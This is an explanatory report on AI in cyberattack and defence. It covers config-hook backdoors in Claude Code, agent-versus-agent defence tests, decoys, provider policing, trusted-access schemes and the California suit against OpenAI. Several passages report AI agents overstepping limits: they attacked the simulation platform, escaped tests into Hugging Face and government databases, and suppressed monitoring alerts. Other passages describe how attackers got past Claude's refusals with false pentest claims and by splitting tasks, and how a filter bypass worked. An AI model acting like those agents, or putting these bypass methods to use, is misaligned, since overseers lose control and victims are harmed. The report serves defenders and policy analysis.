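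The intruders posed as recruiters, using AI-generated profile photos, and sent their targets to fake meeting websites, where they persuaded them to run a "diagnostic" script. Help Net Security reports that, once inside, they moved into the companies' code repositories and changed the settings files for Claude Code. After that, starting Claude Code in one of those projects also downloaded SOMBERMEME, a program that gives an intruder hidden access to the computer.

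This didn't require a flaw in Claude Code. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the settings file can contain hooks, commands that the computer runs at certain moments, such as the start of a session. Teams store the file with their code so that everyone has the same setup. Anyone who can change the repository can therefore run a command on the computer of every colleague who starts Claude Code there. Google hasn't said which kind of hook the group used. But training the model to resist injections wouldn't stop a command that runs at startup, because the command doesn't pass through the model.

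Cornelißen recommends treating these files as code. A team would review every change, name who must approve it, and search the project's history for existing hooks. In this case, a reviewer would have seen a new instruction to download something whenever the assistant started, which is easy to question. But the intruders were already working inside the repositories, so review would have stopped them only if the account they used couldn't approve its own changes.

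Virus scanners are a weak substitute for review. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, describe a malicious task file that security products missed for several days. An instruction file that told agents to steal passwords and keys went undetected for nearly two months. Both work for Google and recommend its AI tool for reading such files. Such a tool can catch what a scanner looking for known malware misses, but it is also a model reading untrusted text, so an attacker can try prompt injection on it.

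Besides commands, reviewers have to check the server addresses in settings files. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two settings files that sent Claude Code's traffic to an unfamiliar company's server instead of Anthropic's. Such a file downloads nothing, but whoever runs the server can read the developer's prompts and source code, and could send back vulnerable code. A team can guard against this by keeping a short list of permitted server addresses and rejecting any settings file with any other address.

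Reviewing changes before they are merged into the main project doesn't protect a reviewer who opens an unapproved change in a coding assistant. It is safer to read the change on the repository's website first, or to open it on an isolated machine. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra also advise giving coding agents access only to the files and services they need. At a cryptocurrency company, that means no computer running a coding assistant should hold keys that can move customers' money.

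## AI defenders against AI intruders in live tests

Tight permissions limit what an intruder can reach, but somebody still has to notice the intrusion and respond while it is happening. People can be too slow, as the PaperCut attacks showed, so researchers have tested whether AI agents can defend a running system while other agents attack it.

### Twenty-three contests

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 contests on Hack The Box, a platform where security workers practise. In each contest, two teams got identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had one agent to attack the other team's machine and one to repair its own. The defending agent had the administrator's password, while the attacking agent had only the target's address. Each contest lasted 15 minutes, and every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

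Of the 46 teams, 25 (54.3%) patched at least one flaw and 13 (28.3%) got into the opponent's machine. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time (p = 0.0193). The 54.3% is a share of teams, although *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports it as a share of vulnerabilities.

A patch that takes the website down isn't much of a defence, so the researchers also applied stricter definitions:

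| What the team achieved | Teams out of 46 | Share | p-value, compared with break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.02 |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Patched a flaw, kept services running and had no intruder | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

More than half of the teams that patched something also lost points for downtime. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Once the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9%, 46 teams were too few to distinguish it from the attackers' 28.3%. The results are consistent with anything from a 22-point lead for the attackers to a 14-point lead for the defenders, so they don't show that the two sides were equal.

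According to the match results, 18 teams kept full uptime and never had an intruder, but 11 of these had patched nothing, and their opponents had failed to get in anyway. The strictest definition's figure of 15.2% therefore understates how many machines came through safely, while counting all 18 would credit defending agents that had fixed nothing. The researchers didn't run contests without defending agents, which would have shown how much the agents helped.

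Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches are affiliated with Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested, and the paper ends by recommending that software to defenders. The agents sometimes needed people to redirect them, so the contests weren't fully autonomous.

### Defenders with a head start

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) did compare networks with and without a defender. The study again involved Alias Robotics, along with CYBER RANGES, a company that sells simulated networks for training. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked four such networks, and the paper reports that defending agents cut its success to between 0 and 55%. Success meant capturing flags (planted files that prove access) on the networks with 6 and 30 machines, and taking full control of machines on the others.

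| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | Weaker defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 4 flags (one machine guarded) |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 18–21 flags (one machine guarded) |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines | 6 | 11 machines (smaller model) |
| Hospital group and government agency | All 15 machines | 0 | 0 machines (smaller model) |

The 55% figure comes from the company network, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. The range excludes the smaller model's failure on that network and the tests in which an agent guarded a single machine. In every test it includes, the defenders had administrator access to all the machines. On the last two networks in the table, they also had a map of the network, access to its monitoring systems and a 30-minute head start.

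Some of the zeros overstate the defenders' success. On the 30-machine network, the defenders set every firewall to reject all traffic. This stops an intruder, but it also makes every server unreachable, so the hospital's patients would be unable to book appointments. The earlier contests would have penalised this, but this test counted only flags.

The attacker took no machines on the last network, which is a fairer result because the defender noticed the scanning after 32 minutes and blocked the attacker 16 minutes later. It's still hard to say how much the agent mattered, because the attacker had needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the undefended network, and the defended run lasted under seven hours. In one undefended session of about four hours, the attacker took only three machines. The attacker also took none when the smaller model was defending, although that model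 put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched for Windows techniques while the attacker was using Linux tools. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts were the main obstacles to the attacker in that run.

On the company network, the defender changed every employee's password but left the default passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands that made the changes. The attacker logged in to that system, read an administrator's new password in the records and took over the network. Still, the attack took 12 hours instead of four, which might give a human team time to step in.

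On the company network and the hospital and government network, each defender had only one run, so luck could explain some of the differences. The attacker was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes detection look easier than it would be in practice.

Mayoral-Vilches also reports that attackers completed 79% of their objectives on an undefended humanoid robot and 14% on a defended one. On a robotic lawn mower, the rates were 75% and 8%. The defence was Alias Robotics' own product, which combines an AI agent with a firewall and other fixed protections, so these figures don't show how much of the reduction came from the agent.

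### What an automatic defender may do

The smaller model detected the intruder on the company network after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6. Four hours into the exercise, the smaller model turned off password logins on its own machine without first setting up a key, which locked it out. It could do nothing for the rest of the test.

An organisation can reduce this risk by letting the agent take only actions that are easy to undo, such as blocking an address or suspending an account, and requiring a person's approval for anything else. But users still lose time before an action is undone. If a monitoring system raised 34 false alarms a week and the agent disconnected the same server for ten minutes each time, the server would be offline for more than five and a half hours a week. Automatic responses work much better with alarms that are almost never false.

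### Decoys

A decoy is a false password, file or machine that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) gives the example of a planted file called passwords.txt. If the hospital put the login for a nonexistent administrator in such a file, any attempt to use that login would raise an alarm, even if the hospital didn't know which flaw the intruder had used. Backup software, for instance, might still cause a few false alarms by opening the file, but the hospital could exclude those in advance.

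AI models seem to fall for such decoys more often than people do. The security company Horizon3 tested 21 models from 10 providers. Its study, *Honeyquest for LLMs* by Prinos, Brush and Denton, compared 10,962 decisions by the models with those of 47 people who attack systems for a living, according to the company's summary, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). The models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time and the people 37%, according to The Straits Times article *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. For some models the rate was above 90%.

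If the rates held on real networks and each decoy were an independent test, an AI intruder that met three decoys would avoid them all about 1% of the time, compared with 25% for a person. In practice the tests aren't independent, because an intruder that recognises one decoy will probably recognise others like it. The study counted decisions, which are easier to collect than completed intrusions but don't show how much damage the decoys would prevent.

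Snehal Antani, chief executive of Horizon3, told The Straits Times that well-placed decoys and a fast response could make AI attackers "completely obsolete". More believably, he also said that a capable attacker may still recognise a decoy, and that companies need patches and access limits too. Horizon3 sells AI-run attack tests and raised $250 million in August, so it benefits from interest in how AI attackers behave.

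Two other companies have run tests closer to real attacks. Booz Allen, a consultancy that promotes its own version of this defence, gave AI attackers two hours in a controlled environment. Its best setup, which combined coordinated decoys with automatic responses, cut the attackers' success by more than 95% compared with no decoys. Simple decoys cut it by less. Tracebit (2026) tested decoys in an Amazon cloud environment and reports that they also made attackers waste time and money on false leads. It ran each model about ten times per scenario, so even a model that set off the alarm in all ten runs could plausibly avoid it up to a quarter of the time.

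### Attackers that expect decoys

An attacker can tell its model that some of what it finds may be fake. *Rouxii* (2026) tested this and found that how well decoys work depends sharply on whether the attacking model has been prompted to reason about deception. Since changing a prompt is easy, the 78.5% is probably a poor guide to how careful attackers will fare, even with today's models.

But a good decoy can fool even a careful attacker. Suppose the hospital's network contains ten real passwords and ten false ones that look exactly alike. An intruder who tries three of them, however clever, has an 89% chance of using at least one false one. An attacker who knows about the decoys can only try fewer passwords or look for differences. Real accounts, for example, have years of logins and old email. The defender has to fake such details convincingly, so decoys will need more upkeep as models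 get better at spotting them.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes decoys that lure an AI attacker into an isolated copy of the system. The paper also cites work that uses prompt injection as a defence. A decoy server could, for instance, return a page with a message that the agent has reached its goal and should stop.

Planted instructions will probably stop working sooner than false passwords. Model makers are training their models to ignore instructions in untrusted text, which also protects attackers who use those models. Planted instructions could also mislead the hospital's own agents if they read the decoy while investigating an alarm.

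### After the break-in

The security company Ensign InfoSecurity published tests of ten advanced models in August 2026. All ten got into the test system, which Ensign called a "trivial task", The Straits Times reports. At least half then struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. Similarly, of the 13 teams that got in during the 2025 contests, six captured an ordinary user's flag and one took full control, although the 15-minute limit probably stopped some of the others.

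Later stages are harder partly because they involve more steps. An agent that succeeds at each of five steps 80% of the time completes all five only 33% of the time, but at 95% per step it completes them 77% of the time. A fairly small improvement in reliability at each step can therefore remove most of this weakness.

This weakness in the later steps of an attack already seems to be disappearing in the best models. GPT-6 Astra had to complete those steps to succeed on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, says it responded to a real intrusion in which an attacker used AI to breach a company's network in under ten hours, work that would have taken several people about two weeks.

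AI intruders may keep triggering alerts even after they become skilled enough to avoid getting stuck. Opus 4.6 set off 4,157 alerts in the first 32 minutes of its attack on the hospital group and government agency. In Irregular's exercises, GPT-6 Astra was almost no better at evading detection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders who rely on catching intruders after entry should therefore invest in alarms and decoys rather than count on the intruder getting stuck.

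### Training agents to attack

In their February 2026 paper *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue that defenders should also train attacking agents of their own. They reason that an attacker who can try thousands of targets cheaply makes money even if nearly every attempt fails, and that training models to refuse and restricting access to them can't stop someone who runs and retrains an open-weight model. They conclude that defenders need agents that attack copies of the defenders' systems and show which flaws real attackers would use.

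The claim about costs has held up well. Zhuo and colleagues answered the objection that criminals would avoid unreliable agents by arguing that criminals had adopted earlier tools, such as phishing kits, when those were unreliable. The ARTEX and PaperCut attacks later in the year support their argument. They are also right that attackers can get around a provider's restrictions by using open-weight models, but those models still trail the best closed ones by some months, so restrictions can give defenders time to make repairs.

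Whether better defence requires training agents to attack is less clear. Mozilla fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox without building an exploit for each one. In Alias Robotics' tests on networks with 6 and 30 machines, the smaller model captured no flags as an attacker but matched Opus 4.6 as a defender. But it failed to defend the company network, where defence required more judgement than closing off machines does.

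Attacking agents are most useful to defenders who can't fix everything. At curl, for example, few of the reports from Anthropic's scanner turned out to be vulnerabilities. An agent that could show which reports lead to a working attack would help the maintainers decide what to fix first. Existing models may be good enough for this. Zhuo and colleagues wanted specially trained agents because those of early 2026 mostly followed workflows that people had designed, but two months later Anthropic had Mythos Preview.

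Someone could steal or misuse such an agent, or it could attack the wrong target. To limit these risks, Zhuo and colleagues propose testing every version and restricting access to each according to its capabilities. The agents would work only in audited, isolated networks, with logs that reveal tampering. Developers would use records of the agents' attacks to train and release separate agents that can only detect, diagnose and repair flaws.

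Isolation has the worst record of any safeguard so far. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from an internal test. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments, attacking agents that couldn't reach their targets attacked the platform running the simulation instead. In one run, the attacker found the defender's instructions, including the administrator passwords, on a machine they shared. The researchers then separated the machines and told the agents what was out of bounds. Separate machines are the better protection, since an agent can ignore an instruction. Anyone who runs such an agent should first have people try to break out of the test network with the same access the agent will have.

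Releasing only defensive agents would lower the risk but not remove it. An agent that can explain the cause of a flaw gives attackers much of what they need to exploit it, and a suggested patch can reveal the flaw just as a published one does. Zhuo and colleagues doubt that training a model to refuse would keep criminals from using these skills, and suggest that the surrounding system should control who has access to them.

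## Model providers policing their own services

An agent that runs on a commercial model sends every request through the provider's servers, so the provider can read requests, block them and close the account. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and traced it to a group that it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group's attempts to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful succeeded.

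### The espionage campaign of 2025

Claude's training should have made it refuse this work. The attackers got around that by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each intrusion into small jobs that looked harmless individually, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked. Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but does not say which signal led to the detection or how long the attackers had already been active.

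The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Banning accounts one by one can alert attackers, who may then move their remaining work elsewhere, but waiting to map the whole operation gives them more time inside their victims' networks. After the investigation, Anthropic improved its filters and began building a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

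Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this partly on the speed of the attackers' software, which at its peak made several requests a second, far more than a person could type. Claude also read much more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was sorting stolen files rather than giving advice. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as launching an exploit, and the choice of which data to take.

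Anthropic's estimate that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort is less exact than it looks, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured effort. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did between 1% and 14% of the work in these examples. A high request rate also shows only that software was sending the requests. The attackers built that software and presumably put some of the planning into it.

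The main criticism of Anthropic's account is that outsiders couldn't check it. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, so other companies couldn't search their own records for the same intruders. Anthropic may have shared these details privately with the organisations it notified. One reason to believe the account is that parts of it make Anthropic's product look bad. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. But Anthropic, which sells AI, also used the report to recommend AI for defence.

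### From refusals to shared intelligence

A provider's first safeguard is the model's refusal of harmful requests, which depends on the information available to it. If a user claims to be testing a client's network, for example, the model cannot contact the client to confirm this.

The next safeguard is filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and can stop a response. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately makes them block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who finds a small gap usually reaches only this harmless material. In the Larkspur example, a narrow filter would block a request for an invitation that runs commands on the recipient's computer. A broader filter might also block a question about why long event titles crash the library, even though the person asking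 could easily be the maintainer.

Users need to know when a provider limits a model's responses. A hidden limit may slow attackers, but it may also lead defenders to conclude that the code they are checking is safe. If a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. In June 2026, the company withdrew other, covert limits on Fable 5 after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", as Goldman reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

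Providers can spot misuse by looking at an account's requests together. A request to list the machines on a network is routine, but an account that does this to 30 unrelated organisations in a week deserves a closer look. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI monitors traffic to its most capable cyber models and can suspend access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a business customer gives each of its users an identifier, OpenAI can suspend one user after a human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole business may lose access.

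After an investigation, the provider can ban the account, warn the victims and share what it has learned. A ban does little to stop an attacker who has another account ready. A warning can do more, because it lets the victim shut out an intruder who already has working passwords and no longer needs the model. Sharing the findings lets other providers look for the same group. Anthropic has promised to give the US government its threat reports before publication and to notify it quickly of serious bypasses.

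### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are attackers. A detector flags 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users. That is 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users, so banning every flagged account would remove about 11 innocent users for each attacker.

A second check improves this a lot, depending on how often it clears innocent users. In the table, the reviewer confirms 90% of the flagged attackers.

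| Check | Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Plus a reviewer who wrongly confirms 5% of innocent users | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Plus a reviewer who wrongly confirms 1% of innocent users | 81 | 10 | 89% |

At half an hour per account, the reviews would take about 545 hours, or a week's work for 14 people. The second check would probably also do worse than the table shows, because false alarms are more likely for users whose work looks like an attack, such as penetration testers and malware analysts. The same behaviour that set off the detector may also mislead the reviewer.

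Misuse detection can also flag people who only work near the security industry. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter writes that OpenAI closed his account for "cyber abuse" because he had pasted in the CVs of people applying for jobs as authorised hackers, and that it rejected his appeal with a form letter. Nobody has verified his story, but he describes the kind of error that the arithmetic predicts. A provider should therefore start with a step it can undo, such as blocking only cyber requests, and close an account only after a person has reviewed it.

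### Trusted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

Trusted access reduces false alarms by checking people before they make a suspicious request. OpenAI's scheme is Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Blue: defensive work | Defense Access: defensive work |
| Organisations only | Red: authorised attack tests and exploit writing | Red Team Access (up to 75 users) and Specialized Access (up to 25) |
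| Identity check for individuals | Identity verification, a paid plan and a physical security key | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie |
| Record-keeping | No automatic exemption from data retention | Retention required, with exemptions for some organisations |
| If a filter blocks approved work | Contact support with the details of the request | Submit a false-positive form |
| If the application fails | Retry if OpenAI offers another attempt | Reapply after seven days |

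The lower levels cover tasks such as incident response, malware analysis and checking reported flaws. OpenAI doesn't relax the guardrails on its strongest general models at these levels, so Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6 Astra. Red users get fewer refusals from both and can also use specialised cyber models. The most capable of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. It found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

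Anthropic's Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and exploit development, while its Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic does not permit extortion, attacks that knock services offline or mass destruction of data at any level. The company also told an applicant by email that it will keep blocking ransomware development whatever a user's status (Anthropic, 2026).

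Approved users accept more surveillance in return for fewer refusals. Anthropic requires data retention by default and has people review automated safety flags. It is preparing to let eligible organisations store this data in cloud systems they control, which should help hospitals and others with confidential data. OpenAI requires organisations that want to use GPT-6 Cyber without normal data retention to set up a separate form of safety processing.

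The appeals are weaker than the entry checks. OpenAI says its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. It once removed some Blue users' access because of a technical error in its verification process, then asked them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is still too long for a company already under attack. It aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but currently takes longer.

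Both schemes leave out independent researchers who need to build exploits, because only organisations can apply for the access that allows it. OpenAI also excludes people under 18 and those in regions where Daybreak isn't available. Anthropic excludes users of its free plan. It also requires a small testing firm without a recognised credential to have at least a year of business registration and two certified testers. The curl project isn't a legal entity, so its maintainers would probably have to apply individually for Defense Access. They could then ask Claude whether a reported flaw is real, but it might still refuse to write a full exploit to prove it.

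Security companies need separate permission to use either scheme for their customers. This is sensible, because a provider's vetting of a security company does not cover that company's customers. A clinic that outsources its security therefore depends on its contractor having that permission.

The schemes are small compared with the need. According to TestingCatalog, OpenAI was expanding Daybreak's predecessor in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of potential users Anthropic has estimated. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* also acknowledges that its vetting checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

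### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US government order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to the company statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern.

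According to Anthropic's 30 June account of why Fable 5 was unavailable, Amazon researchers had found a way to get past the model's filters and have it identify several vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that demonstrated an exploit. The government learned of the researchers' report and responded with export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

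Anthropic argues that the bypass revealed nothing dangerous. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the order took a useful model away from defenders for almost three weeks, while attackers could still get the same capabilities elsewhere. But Anthropic chose the comparisons, and a bypass that exposes something minor can lead to a more serious one. CAISI also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong.

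To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Both the suspension and the extra refusals hindered defenders.

Anthropic has since been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure. The scale would be most useful if somebody other than the model's maker did the scoring, since the maker loses revenue when its model is taken offline because of a high score.

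### Traffic the provider can't see or recognise

Attackers who run an open-weight model privately, as many ARTEX users could, send no traffic to a provider. Attackers can also split their work among several providers. Suppose an intrusion takes 20 suspicious requests and each provider investigates an account after six in one day. If the attacker sends five requests to each of four providers, no provider investigates. Providers could catch this by pooling their alerts, but they would also be sharing information about many innocent customers.

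Bans work badly against attackers who treat accounts as disposable. In May 2026, Google's analysts described automated systems that register accounts, exploit free trials and then abandon the accounts, according to a summary by TraeAI. Some underground sellers offer access to models at discounts of up to 97% and replace any account that a provider blocks, according to a Financial Times report relayed by LB.ua's *FT* (2026).

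Stolen access is harder still to recognise because the account belongs to a real customer with a clean history. Criminals steal the customer's API key, a password that software uses to reach the model, or break into its cloud account. This is called LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises Google's findings from November:

| Google's 2026 finding | Figure |
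|---|---|
| Fraudulent charges in one day, in some cases | over $100,000 |
| Highest total at one organisation | about $1 million |
| Requests with keys stolen for one resale service | over 500,000 in under eight hours |
| Price of that service's unlimited plan | about $60 a month |
| Price of a comparable legitimate plan | $100–250 a month |

The attackers made half a million requests in eight hours, or about 17 a second. These cost the victim nearly $1 million, almost $2 per request. The resale service, Jet Night, would have to sell about 16,700 monthly plans to take in that much. The thieves can sell so cheaply because their victims pay for the computing.

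Demand for AI accounts on underground forums is growing. Their average price more than doubled in 2026, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026), a report on Google's September findings. Better policing could also raise prices by making accounts scarce, but Google saw many more sellers as well as buyers, so demand is probably the larger cause.

Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) explains that the provider treats calls made with stolen keys as normal use and bills the customer for them. Google's analysts attribute several outages at Jet Night to victims who discovered the theft and cancelled their keys. In those cases the customers apparently noticed the theft themselves, although the provider could see a sudden jump in traffic at least as well. A hard spending limit would cap the loss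 even if no one identified the thief.

Stolen accounts are especially dangerous in trusted access programs because they may have fewer guardrails. Anthropic makes Defense Access users replace their keys at least every seven days, but the Jet Night thieves needed only eight hours. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting static keys for Defense Access, which should help more than replacing them regularly.

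### The case for self-policing and the conflict of interest

The best argument for letting providers police themselves is that nobody else sees the traffic. Each of the roughly 30 organisations in the 2025 campaign could see only the attack on itself, while Anthropic could connect the attacks. A provider can also cut off an account within minutes, long before a court or regulator could act.

Providers profit from the activity they are supposed to police. Strict filters annoy paying customers, investigations cost money, and admitting misuse can bring lawsuits. But publishing a dramatic case that the company has already stopped is good advertising. The cases a provider chooses to publish are therefore poor evidence of how many it misses.

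AI companies have often taken weeks or months to disclose that their agents had escaped from tests, and have sometimes done so only after independent researchers had found out, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over such incidents. The case is about OpenAI's control of its own test agents, not its customers, but it involves the same assumption that a company with all the records will notice trouble and stop it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring. His office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

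The state says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. It alleges that agents got into outside databases, including government databases with sensitive health information, and compromised OpenAI's own systems. It also accuses the company of answering its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the risky ones.

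OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office. No court has tested the allegations. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

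Hugging Face contained the July intrusion before OpenAI contacted it, although the agents were running in OpenAI's own test. This fact, which doesn't depend on the lawsuit, counts against the strongest argument for self-policing. The ability to act within minutes is of little use if nobody is watching, or if the agents can interfere with the monitoring. In October, OpenAI reported that some agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts, according to the Associated Press.

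The accord that AI companies reached with the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. It leaves policing to the companies that see the traffic, which lets them act quickly, but it does not legally require them to disclose what they see, even when they have a reason to stay quiet. California's lawsuit could change this indirectly. If a court agrees that false assurances about safety break consumer protection law, companies that advertise their voluntary promises may have to keep them, though they may also respond by making vaguer promises.

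The Fable 5 order showed that governments can compel companies to act. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order on advanced AI that Fortune (2026) describes as a voluntary collaboration with AI companies. Such a quick move from a voluntary scheme to a worldwide shutdown leaves users and companies with little idea of what the rules are. Anthropic has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of advanced models, and for a transparent process when the government intervenes.

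### What outsiders would need to see

To check a claim like the 80 to 90% figure, an investigator would need a random sample of the attackers' sessions and a definition of what counts as one action. Two people could independently mark each action as the model's or the operator's. If the model had chosen 340 of 400 sampled actions, its share would be 85%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. The investigator would also need logs from some victims to confirm that the intrusions happened, and could keep the victims' names confidential.

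A provider's reports don't include the attackers it misses, so measuring how many it misses takes a different test. Outside testers could open 200 accounts without telling the monitoring team and use them to attack practice networks that the testers own. If the provider caught 180, its detection rate would be about 90% for attacks of that kind. In some tests, the testers should simulate an attacker using a customer's stolen access, with the customer's consent, and record whether the provider or the customer noticed first.

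False alarms also need checking, because otherwise a provider could score well by banning everyone who mentions an exploit. An auditor could review a random sample of bans and rejected applications and publish how many were mistakes. For stolen accounts, providers could report how long the fraud lasted and how much of the bill the victims had to pay.

An auditor also has to know that the records are complete. The provider could publish a hash of each day's logs, as Anthropic does for its vulnerability reports, so that the auditor could detect later changes. The hashes wouldn't reveal events that the monitoring never recorded, so the auditor should also compare the logs with separate records, such as network traffic and bills.

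Customers have good reasons to object to auditors reading the logs, which contain their source code and, in a hospital's case, perhaps patients' details. To protect this data, auditors could work on the provider's premises and take away only totals. If a customer is exempt from data retention, the provider may have no old requests to examine, so auditors could test the filters on new requests but couldn't reconstruct an earlier attack. Some American legislators want to make independent security audits compulsory for the most powerful models, which would also settle whether a provider can turn an auditor away.

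## Certifying products and defensive practice

An audit of a model provider's records can show how well the provider polices its customers, but checking whether a hospital's mail program is safe to use takes a different test. A certificate can cover a product, an organisation's procedures, the skill of a person who tests systems, or an AI model's resistance to attack.

| What the certificate covers | Who tests | Against what | How often | What a pass leaves unproved |
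|---|---|---|---|---|
| A product | Its maker, or an outside assessor for riskier products | Legal requirements and technical standards | Before sale, with later checks | That nobody will find a new flaw next week |
| An organisation's procedures | An outside auditor | A list of controls, such as installing updates on time | Typically every year | That the software it buys is sound |
| A tester's competence | An examining body | Practice machines or written questions | Once, sometimes with renewal after a few years | That the tester worked carefully on this job |
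| A model's resistance to attack | The developer, a hired company or a government institute | A chosen set of attacks on a limited budget | Usually before release | That it resists other methods or more attempts |

Suppose the hospital's mail program has passed a product assessment, its IT department has a certificate for its procedures, and a qualified tester found nothing wrong with the network. An attacker could still get the AI assistant to forward messages by putting that instruction in the title of an invitation, because none of those checks covered the assistant. Testing the assistant would help, but an assistant that resists a fixed list of attacks can still fail once an attacker adapts.

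### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's main law on product security is the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, such as phone apps, routers and talking toys, if someone supplies them in the EU as part of a business, even free of charge. It also covers an online service that the maker runs if the product can't perform one of its functions without it, such as the service that lets people open a smart lock from work. The Act excludes medical devices, motor vehicles and certified aviation equipment, which have their own rules.

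A product must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, with secure default settings and, where it makes sense, with automatic security updates switched on. The maker's risk assessment determines how these requirements apply. The maker must also keep a list of the product's software components, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and normally supply security updates free of charge. These duties last at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter.

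Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from most of it unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. This exemption covers much of the equipment that is hardest to defend. For example, the Act wouldn't oblige anyone to fix the old Danfoss refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets.

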